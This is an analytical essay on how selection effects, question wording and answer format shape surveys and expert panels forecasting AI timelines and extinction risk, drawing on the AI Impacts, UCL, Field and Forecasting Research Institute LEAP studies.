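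### What AI Impacts checked

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar has usually been 5%. Critics suspect that worried people were more eager to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased toward an alarmist perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

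The organizers tried to hide the subject at first by describing it in the 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress" and leaving extinction out of the questions until the third page. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Response rates were similar when the invitation carried different logos and affiliations, which is some evidence that recognizing a safety organization didn't make people more likely to reply.

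AI Impacts also looked up the demographics of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at about 66% of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up about 10% of those invited and about 6.6% of those who replied, so even a ten-point difference between men's and women's average estimates would shift the overall average by only a third of a point. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the base rate. They expected powerful AI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results more alarming.

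The most convincing check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked only at those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. This group's median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had barely considered the topic are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they were campaigning about it.

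This rules out the explanation that activists produced the 5%, but it doesn't rule out every kind of selection. A researcher who is anxious about AI might open an email about its future, while one who thinks all such forecasts are nonsense might delete the email. Both could say they have thought "a little" about the subject, so filtering by how much respondents have thought doesn't remove the difference in their willingness to reply.

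Comparing the two groups' medians is also a weak test. If most people choose among 1%, 5% and 10%, many of the low answers could be missing and the median would still be 5%. Comparing the groups' averages, or the share of each that gave very high answers, would be a stricter test.

Grace considers people who refuse because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be 10% of non-respondents. If so, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they all put the risk at zero, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the replies. AI Impacts reports that this percentile is still 5% for one of its two sets of extinction questions, so refusals on that scale wouldn't change the headline figure, at least for that set.

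Checks on the respondents can't settle what the other 85% think. At least 38% of respondents gave a 10% or higher chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Nobody believes either extreme, but the reasons for rejecting them come from checks like these, not from the number of replies. On balance, selective replying is a poor explanation of the 5% median, though it could still have moderately raised the average or the number of very high estimates.

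### A headline without a denominator

The survey that Sandle reported in November, which found a majority for slowing or stopping, can't be examined as closely because the original has proved hard to trace and Sandle's summary gives no sampling frame, number of respondents or response rate.

A small selection effect could produce such a majority. Suppose 55% of those who replied favoured slowing or stopping. If people with that view were 22% more likely to reply than others, the full list of people invited would have been evenly split. Differences in willingness to reply are often bigger than that. In the AI Impacts survey, the gap between women and men was about 50%, even though the invitation was designed to keep the topic vague. An invitation that mentioned a slowdown would attract people with strong views about one, who might be on either side.

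Until someone produces the questionnaire and the list, the figure describes only the people who answered and shouldn't carry much weight in an argument about what AI researchers want.

### Counting heads in interviews

Response rates matter less for interview studies. Euan McLean's 2024 study consisted of 17 interviews with AI safety experts. That's a good way to learn how people in the field think about strategy, but there's no way to tell from it how common their views are outside the field.

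Field and colleagues sought a more varied group by recruiting at conference workshops, where they found eight of their 25 participants, as well as through literature searches and referrals. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The interviews are most useful for the arguments people gave. Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects alone. They disagreed about how fast this would happen and where it would lead. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

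Participants also discussed whether companies would release AI that can do AI research. In 12 interviews people said a release would help competitors, and in 10 they said scarce computing power would be worth more inside the company. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. In 10 interviews people gave an argument for release, which was that companies have to sell products to keep raising money.

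The study's counts are inconsistent. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use, but the results section says that half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected this, while six gave more nuanced answers. The study's best-known number, the 20 of 25 who named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, also differs from a later count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the interviews a "survey" and, based on one of the study's figures, counts 14 of 25 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. These discrepancies may have arisen because the study's first author identified the themes by hand, while the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the figures.

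### Did the concern come first?

The split between academics and company researchers may partly reflect who applies for jobs at the companies, like the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. Skeptics make the same point about AI safety, where it becomes an argument for ignoring the experts. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are much more likely than others to go into AI safety.
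2. Safety researchers would therefore be worried on average even if the danger were small.
3. If a group would hold a view whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
4. So the concern of safety researchers should carry no weight.

People who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so their worry is weak evidence that the danger is serious, just as priests' belief is weak evidence that God exists. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and then learns that most safety researchers are worried. If there was a 90% chance of finding this when the danger is serious and an 80% chance when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 11%. For a group that wasn't selected for worry, the two chances might be 60% and 20%, and the same finding would raise the estimate to 25%.

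The first premise is very plausible, since few people would work on preventing a disaster they think impossible, but it isn't true of everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Field cites among researchers who think intelligent machines could endanger civilization, spent decades in ordinary AI research before they became known for warning about it, so fear of AI can't explain why they entered the field. But choosing famous converts as examples is also a selection effect. Yann LeCun, who had a similar career, puts the risk at effectively zero.

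The step from the first premise to the second may have other problems. People may enter the field because they examined the arguments and found them convincing. If better arguments bring in more people, then the size of the field and the quality of its recruits are weak evidence about the danger, even though everyone in it was worried from the start. But a safety researcher who decides that the problem is overblown will probably find other work, and a survey of current safety researchers will miss them. This makes the remaining group look more united than the evidence warrants, which helps the skeptic's case.

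The third premise is fine as stated, but it supports the conclusion only if the filter is perfect. In the example, the news still shifted the estimate by about one percentage point. Changes of mind after people enter the field are stronger evidence. If people joined with an estimate of 30% and were at 15% or 50% five years later, selection at entry couldn't explain the change. A survey could measure such changes by asking safety researchers what they believed when they started, although memory is unreliable, or by questioning new recruits over several years, including those who leave the field.

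Even if the argument succeeds completely, it only removes a piece of evidence and gives no reason to think the danger is small. It also applies to a count of opinions, not to the researchers' arguments, since anyone can check whether an experiment works without knowing why somebody ran it.

### Optimists choose their work too

The same reasoning applies to AI researchers in general. People who expect AI to do great good have more reason to go into the field than people who find it sinister. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. In a survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

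The ratio of favourable to unfavourable views is about 9.7 to 1 among researchers and 2 to 1 among the public. If career choice explained this whole gap, people with a favourable view would have to be nearly five times as likely to become AI researchers as people with an unfavourable view. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers know more about the technology, most have doctorates, and many earn a living from it, and any of these could make them more positive after they enter the field. The comparison is also between a global sample of researchers and a British sample of the public, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they looked at UK-based researchers separately.

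Views within the sample also vary by employer and by belief. Tech Brew (2025) reported that respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. AI industry workers were a little more willing than the public to let companies train models on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academics sided with the public. A company that hires people who believe in its mission will end up with staff more optimistic than the researchers in these surveys.

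Selection probably biases surveys of general AI researchers less than surveys of AI safety researchers, so their results should be discounted less. Being worried about AI is almost a requirement for working in AI safety, whereas people go into AI research for the mathematics or the salary as well as out of hope. But a skeptic who dismisses safety researchers because of how they entered the field is being inconsistent if they then take the optimism of AI researchers at face value.

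### Familiarity and concern

Skeptics of the entry argument often reply that safety researchers are worried because they know more about the subject. Field's survey seems to support them. Field asked participants how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, and the least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas. One of the four was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

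Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. On this reading, many researchers are relaxed because they haven't heard the arguments, and would worry more if they had.

The opposite reading fits the data equally well. People who worry about AI read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, while people who find the idea far-fetched don't bother. Another of the four terms was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for basing an AI's goals on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Knowing that phrase mostly shows that someone has read one community's writings. Similarly, an atheist would probably do worse than a believer on a quiz about the sacraments, but that wouldn't show that ignorance causes atheism.

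Some of the correlation between familiarity and concern may come from how Field recruited people. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and industry staff averaged about 3.3, a gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations. If the safety researchers were ahead on familiarity by a similar margin, mixing one of them with every ten others would produce a correlation of nearly 0.2, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within each group. For comparison, Field's diagram of linked beliefs shows correlations from 0.25 upward. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation remains.

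The AI Impacts results also count against the idea that exposure makes people worry. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of risk as everyone else. Having thought about a subject isn't the same as knowing its technical terms, and medians hide much of the variation in answers, but a strong effect of exposure should have produced some visible difference.

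An experiment could separate the two readings, and Field's survey contained a small one. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Random assignment removes the problem of worried people choosing to read more. But only about 28 of the 111 participants read each passage, enough to detect just a large effect, and a short passage is a poor substitute for years of reading. A better test would be to pay a few hundred randomly chosen researchers to work through the best arguments on both sides, and ask for their views again several months later.

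### People inside the companies

Employees of the leading AI companies are the best-informed people to ask, because they have seen models that nobody outside has used. If companies keep their best research systems to themselves, as many of the interviewed researchers expect, this advantage will grow. But employees' salaries, shares and friendships depend on the company, so they are also among the least independent people to ask.

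Financial interests push AI company employees in different directions on different questions. An employee with shares gains if investors believe that very capable AI is close, and so has a reason to predict earlier dates than they otherwise would. The same employee gains if the public believes that controlling AI takes few resources, and so has a reason to understate how much it takes. The effect is less clear for questions about whether to slow development. A slowdown would delay revenue, but rules that are hard for newcomers to meet could protect the leading companies.

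It therefore makes sense to give more weight to what insiders say when saying it hurts their own interests. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Perrigo (2026) writes in *The AI Tipping Point* that the resignation drew attention to AI safety amid growing alarm inside the industry. Giving up a job at such a company is a sacrifice, so it's good evidence that the person means what they say, but not that they are right. Resignations also can't serve as a poll, because worried employees who leave make news and contented ones who stay don't.

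*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by company employees, has many more signatories and commits each of them to less, since they don't have to stop working. They include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A junior employee takes little risk by signing what the company's leaders have signed. At least 1,171 insiders were willing to support the request in public, but the statement can't show what share of insiders agree, because some who didn't sign will have disagreed and others will have been busy, cautious or unaware of it.

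Individual risk also keeps people from acting. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, explores a walkout that would go ahead only if enough researchers joined, so that nobody would have to give up a job alone. A confidential survey by an outside organization would be a much less disruptive way to find out what insiders think, and would remove most of the risk.

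Such a survey could also help separate the effects of inside knowledge from those of financial interest. Within one company, the organizers could compare staff who work with unreleased models with staff who don't but who hold similar amounts of stock. If those with access expect faster progress, the reason may be something they have seen in those models. If views vary with the size of people's shareholdings instead, financial interest is the more likely explanation. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because companies may give access to the people who are already most enthusiastic.

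Without evidence of this kind, it is hard for outsiders to tell why AI company leaders' predictions differ from other experts' forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's white paper, reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders say about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The leaders may have known more than the panel, or they may have been promoting their companies. Former employees can partly solve this problem, because they have worked inside the companies and no longer depend on them for a salary. Many still own shares, though, and the field moves so fast that their knowledge goes out of date within months.

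## How wording and answer format change forecasts

Even if everyone invited to a survey replied, the results would depend on the questions. AI Impacts can measure this separately from the effect of who answers, because it gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Random groups of several hundred researchers should hold much the same opinions, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the difference in wording or format.

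Two versions of a question may look alike but be about different things, so a gap between their answers is not always a framing effect. A simple test is whether one careful person could give both answers without contradicting themselves. If so, the versions may be different questions; otherwise, the wording or format has changed what people say about a single question.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides the fullest data on wording because its raw answers are public, but its forecasts are out of date. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round with 1,580 respondents, under a title that ends "sooner than we thought".

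### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). Each person used one format throughout.

One of the events was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the median raw answers, from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

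| Fixed probability | Median number of years | Fixed period | Median probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 years | 50% |

People who gave years put a 10% chance 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away, while people who gave probabilities put them 10 and 40 years away. Nobody can consistently believe that the same event has both a 50% and a 30% chance of happening within 20 years, so this is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues also found a twofold difference after fitting curves to the answers and averaging them, with a 50% chance after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other.

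Answer format also changes forecasts for a single job. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named 2043 or later.

The pattern first appeared in 2016, among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. AI Impacts' note *Chance date bias* calls the evidence modest and says nobody knows which format gives more reliable answers.

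The list of periods may act as a hint. People who see 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that the organizers consider all three plausible, and spread their probabilities across them. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 10% removes the list, but requires people to accept that the chance will reach 10% at some point. Varying the list would be an easy way to test whether it acts as a hint. If people who saw 5, 10 and 20 years gave earlier dates than people who saw 20, 40 and 80, they would be treating it as one.

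The headline forecast of 2047 combines answers from both question formats. The fixed-probability format alone would have given about 2040, and the fixed-year format alone about 2057. Comparisons between survey years are more reliable, because AI Impacts used both formats each time and a constant bias would mostly cancel out. In 2022, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 37 years away. A year later, even the fixed-year format, which produces later dates, gave 34 years, so the mix of formats can't explain why the expected date moved closer.

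### Every task or every occupation

The other large gap in AI Impacts' timelines is between tasks and occupations. "Full automation of labor" means that for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The gap has appeared in all three rounds for which Grace and colleagues report dates:

| Survey | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
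| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Sarma and colleagues explain in their summary that automating all labor also requires economic deployment, but this explanation doesn't match the wording of the questions. Both definitions include an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored it, but it was the same for both questions.

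An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate. "Every task" should include deciding which task comes next and noticing when the plan has stopped working, though a respondent could see these as parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out.

Grace and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". That instruction can't account for much of the gap. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Even if a disruption made automation impossible, the median respondent would need to see about a 93% chance of one to go from 30% to 2%.

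The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and forecast that as well, so they had a hard-to-automate example in mind when they reached the main question. People forecasting "every task" were not asked these questions first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some of them to name the hardest task before giving their forecast.

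A third method of forecasting supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This is only a rough check, because the projection covers one area of AI at a time and ignores any acceleration.

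Adamczewski found that the tasks result has had far more coverage than the occupations result, so most readers have seen only one of the two dates. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) gave a headline figure of 37 years and admitted in parentheses that it "biasedly" left out the occupations question. Anyone who wants to make AI look distant can just as easily quote the occupations figure from the same survey.

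### From raw answers to one curve

AI Impacts calculated 2047 and 2116 by combining many respondents' answers. Each respondent supplied three points, for example a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and then averaged the curves. The choices made in fitting and averaging can change the result.

For the first step AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the fit has to compromise. AI Impacts chose the curve that minimized

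$$\sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a probability in the respondent's answers and $\hat p_i$ is the curve's value at the same date. Adamczewski found that this often sacrifices one point completely. In one case a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The formula counts that as an error of ten percentage points, no worse than a move from 50% to 60%, although it turns a 1-in-10 doubt into a 1-in-5,000 doubt. Adamczewski argues for a different measure of error,

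$$-\sum_i \big[p_i \log \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big],$$

which penalizes false certainty much more heavily. Better still is a flexible curve that goes through all three points. For the group forecast, though, none of this matters much, because replacing the gamma curves hardly changes the average.

The second step, combining the individual forecasts, matters a lot. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000, while the median was 70. AI Impacts instead averages everyone's probability for each calendar year, and Adamczewski takes the median of those probabilities.

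The mean and median differ most when opinion is split. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Suppose 55 of 100 people say 95% and the other 45 say 5%. The mean is 54.5% and the median is 95%. If ten people change sides, the mean falls to 45.5% and the median to 5%. Neither figure describes a typical respondent, and the median can move across almost the whole scale when a few people change their answers.

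Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and also combines the tasks and occupations questions:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations is slightly different from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

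The same survey answers can therefore support a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. The combined forecast also looks more certain than the original ones. Its probability rises from 20% to 80% over 55 years, compared with 79 years for tasks alone, mostly because the median discards the most extreme respondents. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, but is more confident that a summary should show the range of opinion. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

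Combining the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one date, 2073, is a reasonable way to average out a framing effect, but only if respondents took both questions to be about the same event. If they had two different milestones in mind, the combined date isn't a forecast for either one.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a much larger effect of format, from a test on members of the public. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after reading examples of unlikely events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second, as a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective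 Altruism Forum.

The two versions differ in both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell from these medians which difference affected the forecasts. Asking some people for a percentage after the lightning example, and others for "1 in X" without it, would separate the two effects.

If the same thing happens to AI researchers, the 5% in AI Impacts' surveys could mean "very small". In AI Impacts' methods FAQ, Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave answers above 5%, and it would be strange if 10% and 50% were confused ways of writing tiny numbers too. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that even if others replicate it, the lower answers may not be the better ones. If reflection led people to the lower numbers, researchers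 who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower estimates than the rest, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

The first reply rules out rounding, but a person may have no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction is unlikely but not absurd, and may express that feeling as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last reply is weaker than it looks, because people who take the danger seriously are more likely to have spent time on it. The point about replication is the strongest, and it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. The 1 in 15 million estimate is fifty times smaller than the lightning figure that respondents had just read, and they may simply have been looking for a number that sounded much rarer than lightning.

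This result is a framing effect under the usual broad definition, because the answer format changed the estimates people gave for the same event. One of the panel report's authors disagrees, and thinks it concerns the separate problem of measuring small probabilities. The result shows that members of the public don't have a stable estimate of the probability of extinction, so their 5% shouldn't be treated as one. Whether AI researchers have a stable estimate is still unknown, but an experiment testing both formats on a few hundred of them would do much to answer the question.

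### What AI Impacts varied, and what it didn't

AI Impacts has tested several wordings of its extinction question and found much smaller effects. In 2023 it randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. In the first, respondents estimated the chance that progress in AI leads to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the second, they estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The third added a 100-year limit to the first. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. All respondents also estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, and the median was again 5%. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad.

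The 10% median for extinction from losing control of AI is inconsistent with the 5% median for extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one way the second could happen. Naming a cause often makes an outcome seem more probable, and that may have happened here. But people favor round numbers, and 5% and 10% are neighboring choices, so a modest change in opinion is enough to double the median.

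Grace concludes that the finding of at least 5% is robust across versions of the question. That is fair for the versions tested, but they all ask for a percentage and could all be wrong in the same way. Their agreement therefore can't answer the objection from the "1 in X" test.

Grace also acknowledges a problem with the outcome respondents were asked about. AI Impacts deliberately included "disempowerment" alongside extinction, since humanity could lose everything that matters to it without dying out. Nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between the two, and some described dangers other than extinction in their written comments. A headline about a "5% chance of extinction" therefore describes a narrower outcome than the survey question did.

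### A risk can be serious without being the greatest worry

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London seems to contradict all this. They asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to the focus on speculative long-term risks, and thinks the answers suggest that researchers see AI more as "normal technology" than as a potential superintelligence.

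The two results are compatible, because a person's estimate of a risk doesn't determine whether it is their greatest worry. Even if every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5%, the share naming it as their greatest worry could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took both extinction and other harms from AI seriously. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, and more than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. If Grace and colleagues had asked each respondent for only one worry, many would presumably have named one of those three.

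Small percentages are also normal for an open question. One London researcher sorted a tenth of the 3,718 written answers into 65 categories, and the team then revised the scheme and ended up with 51. No category was large:

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
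| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Only a minority of researchers named any given concern in this table, including existential risk. The 4.0% figure for privacy doesn't mean that the other researchers dismiss it. When the same people chose from a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among their top three. "Privacy" and "data without consent" aren't identical, but the contrast shows how many fewer people can mention a concern when they have to think of it themselves and may name only one.

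The 3% also depends on the team's categories, which separate "alignment and control" from existential risk. The team's example of an alignment and control answer is a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests. Some people who gave such answers may have been thinking of a catastrophe, and others of a bad decision about a loan. An answer could have up to three codes, so the two categories together cover between 4% and 7% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. Even 7% is below the share for "impact on jobs".

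O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts' approach treats researchers as people with special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. The objection has some merit, since a researcher who thinks extinction is a silly topic still has to put a number on it, and newspapers print the number. Asking researchers for their one greatest worry, though, leaves out just as much. The answers can show what researchers would put first, which is useful for deciding what a regulator should work on this year, but not how many of them think a catastrophe is likely enough to need preventing.

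### A share of votes is not a probability

The dispute over the LEAP panel's 23% began with its first report, in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Forecasters can be rewarded for accuracy only if someone can later determine who was right, and no measurement in 2030 will settle whether progress has been "moderate". So the Institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the Institute at first presented these as the chances of each scenario.

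Let $V$ be the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" in 2030. A panelist who forecasts $V$ is predicting the size of a vote, as when a pollster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of it. The pollster may be 70% or 95% sure that the candidate will win, and the 55% doesn't tell you which. Three panelists could all answer 23% for different reasons:

- The first is certain that the panel will split and that 23% will choose "rapid". For this person the chance that "rapid" comes first is zero.
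- The second expects the panel to be unanimous, and gives a 23% chance that it will be unanimous for "rapid".
- The third gives a 46% chance that half the panel will choose "rapid", with the other half divided between the two alternatives, and a 54% chance that nobody will.

Only the second person's answer is also the probability that the panel will choose "rapid". To come first among three options, "rapid" needs more than a third of the votes. If panelists reported their average expectation of $V$, then

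$$P\big(V > \tfrac13\big) \le \frac{0.23}{1/3} = 0.69.$$

The answers are therefore consistent with any chance from 0% to 69% that "rapid" will be the most popular choice. The 23% is the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid".

Panelists may not even have reported an average. *A major flaw* gives the example of asking experts to forecast what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Volcanologists will agree about whether it has, so someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% could sensibly answer 100%, the more likely result. The critic could see no way to get from such answers to a probability. There is a way if the forecaster knows how the organizers will score the answer. The best answer is the average, 51%, if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median, 100%, if the penalty is the size of the error.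 But few people work this out in the middle of a survey.

A report author first defended using probabilities, arguing that the vote is a proxy for the truth because crowds tend to judge well. The author agreed to add that each scenario was the "best match" and to clarify in the paper that the method relied on the crowd's judgment, but still saw the results as probabilities. Another forum user, titotal, then continued the argument about votes. By 2 December 2025, the Institute had corrected the wording in the report and its announcement.

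The Institute had reported the panelists' answer to one question as their answer to another. This was not a framing effect, since nobody had shown that a different wording changed their answers.

### Was the slowest scenario already fast?

The correction did not address the critic's original complaint, which was that even the slowest scenario includes a lot of progress. In that scenario for 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and robots can load the dishwasher in some homes. No option describes a world in which AI stalls. The critic suspected that panelists treat that progress as the minimum and raise all their forecasts.

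The report author replied that "best match" covers futures slower than the slow one, that the panel was sophisticated enough to see this, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired people out. Some panelists had said that the slow scenario had already arrived. The critic answered that even sophisticated people are prone to anchoring, in which a number or example influences later judgments. This seems right, since published AI researchers double their timelines when the answer format changes. But that result only shows that an effect is possible. The critic also conceded that nobody can measure the bias with only one version of the question.

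The Institute could easily test whether the list of scenarios influences forecasts by showing half the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025. The new option should take votes only from "slow", because people who expect "moderate" or "rapid" progress already have an option that fits better. If forecasts for "rapid" also fell, the list itself would have been influencing people. The author said that the Institute was building tests of framing into the panel and would publish them.

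The claim that the scenario assumed too much progress now looks weaker for software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found by May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. The critic's best example was household robots, which the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect until mid-2032. A scenario that covers both software and robots can assume too little progress in one and too much in the other, and it is unclear from a vote for the "best match" which part the voter had in mind.

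### When will the panel agree that general intelligence exists?

In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute asked for forecasts of AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

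These forecasts are also about votes, but here the 80% is a true probability, because the Institute asked how likely it was that a majority of the panel would agree. That event isn't quite the same as the arrival of AGI. If the most skeptical half of the panel takes five years to be persuaded, the vote comes five years after AGI arrives.

The 2050 date also assumes that the vote happens, a condition headlines are likely to drop. The experts' answers put the chance of a vote at 80% and the chance of agreement by 2050, if there is a vote, at 50%, which implies only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057. Dropping the condition therefore makes the headline date about seven years earlier, although this estimate is rough because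 it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.

The Institute's post gives two definitions of AGI. In the main text, it is a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In a footnote, it is a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The second is much harder to meet because it compares the system with the best human rather than a 90th-percentile professional. The post says the 80% forecast is "according to this definition", referring to the one in the main text, which also has the exact thresholds panelists would need to vote. Panelists therefore probably saw that definition, and the footnote is a loose summary of it, though the post doesn't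 say so. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date should include the main-text definition.

This 2050 date is close to AI Impacts' 2047 largely by coincidence. AI Impacts' milestone covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's milestone is easier on all three counts, and the panelists answered two and a half years later, yet their date is three years later than AI Impacts'. The condition, the wait for a majority and the different mix of experts could all have contributed to the later date.

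Another pair of answers from the same wave looks more like a framing effect. METR's benchmark measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the record would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But when the Institute asked for the year in which AI would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030.

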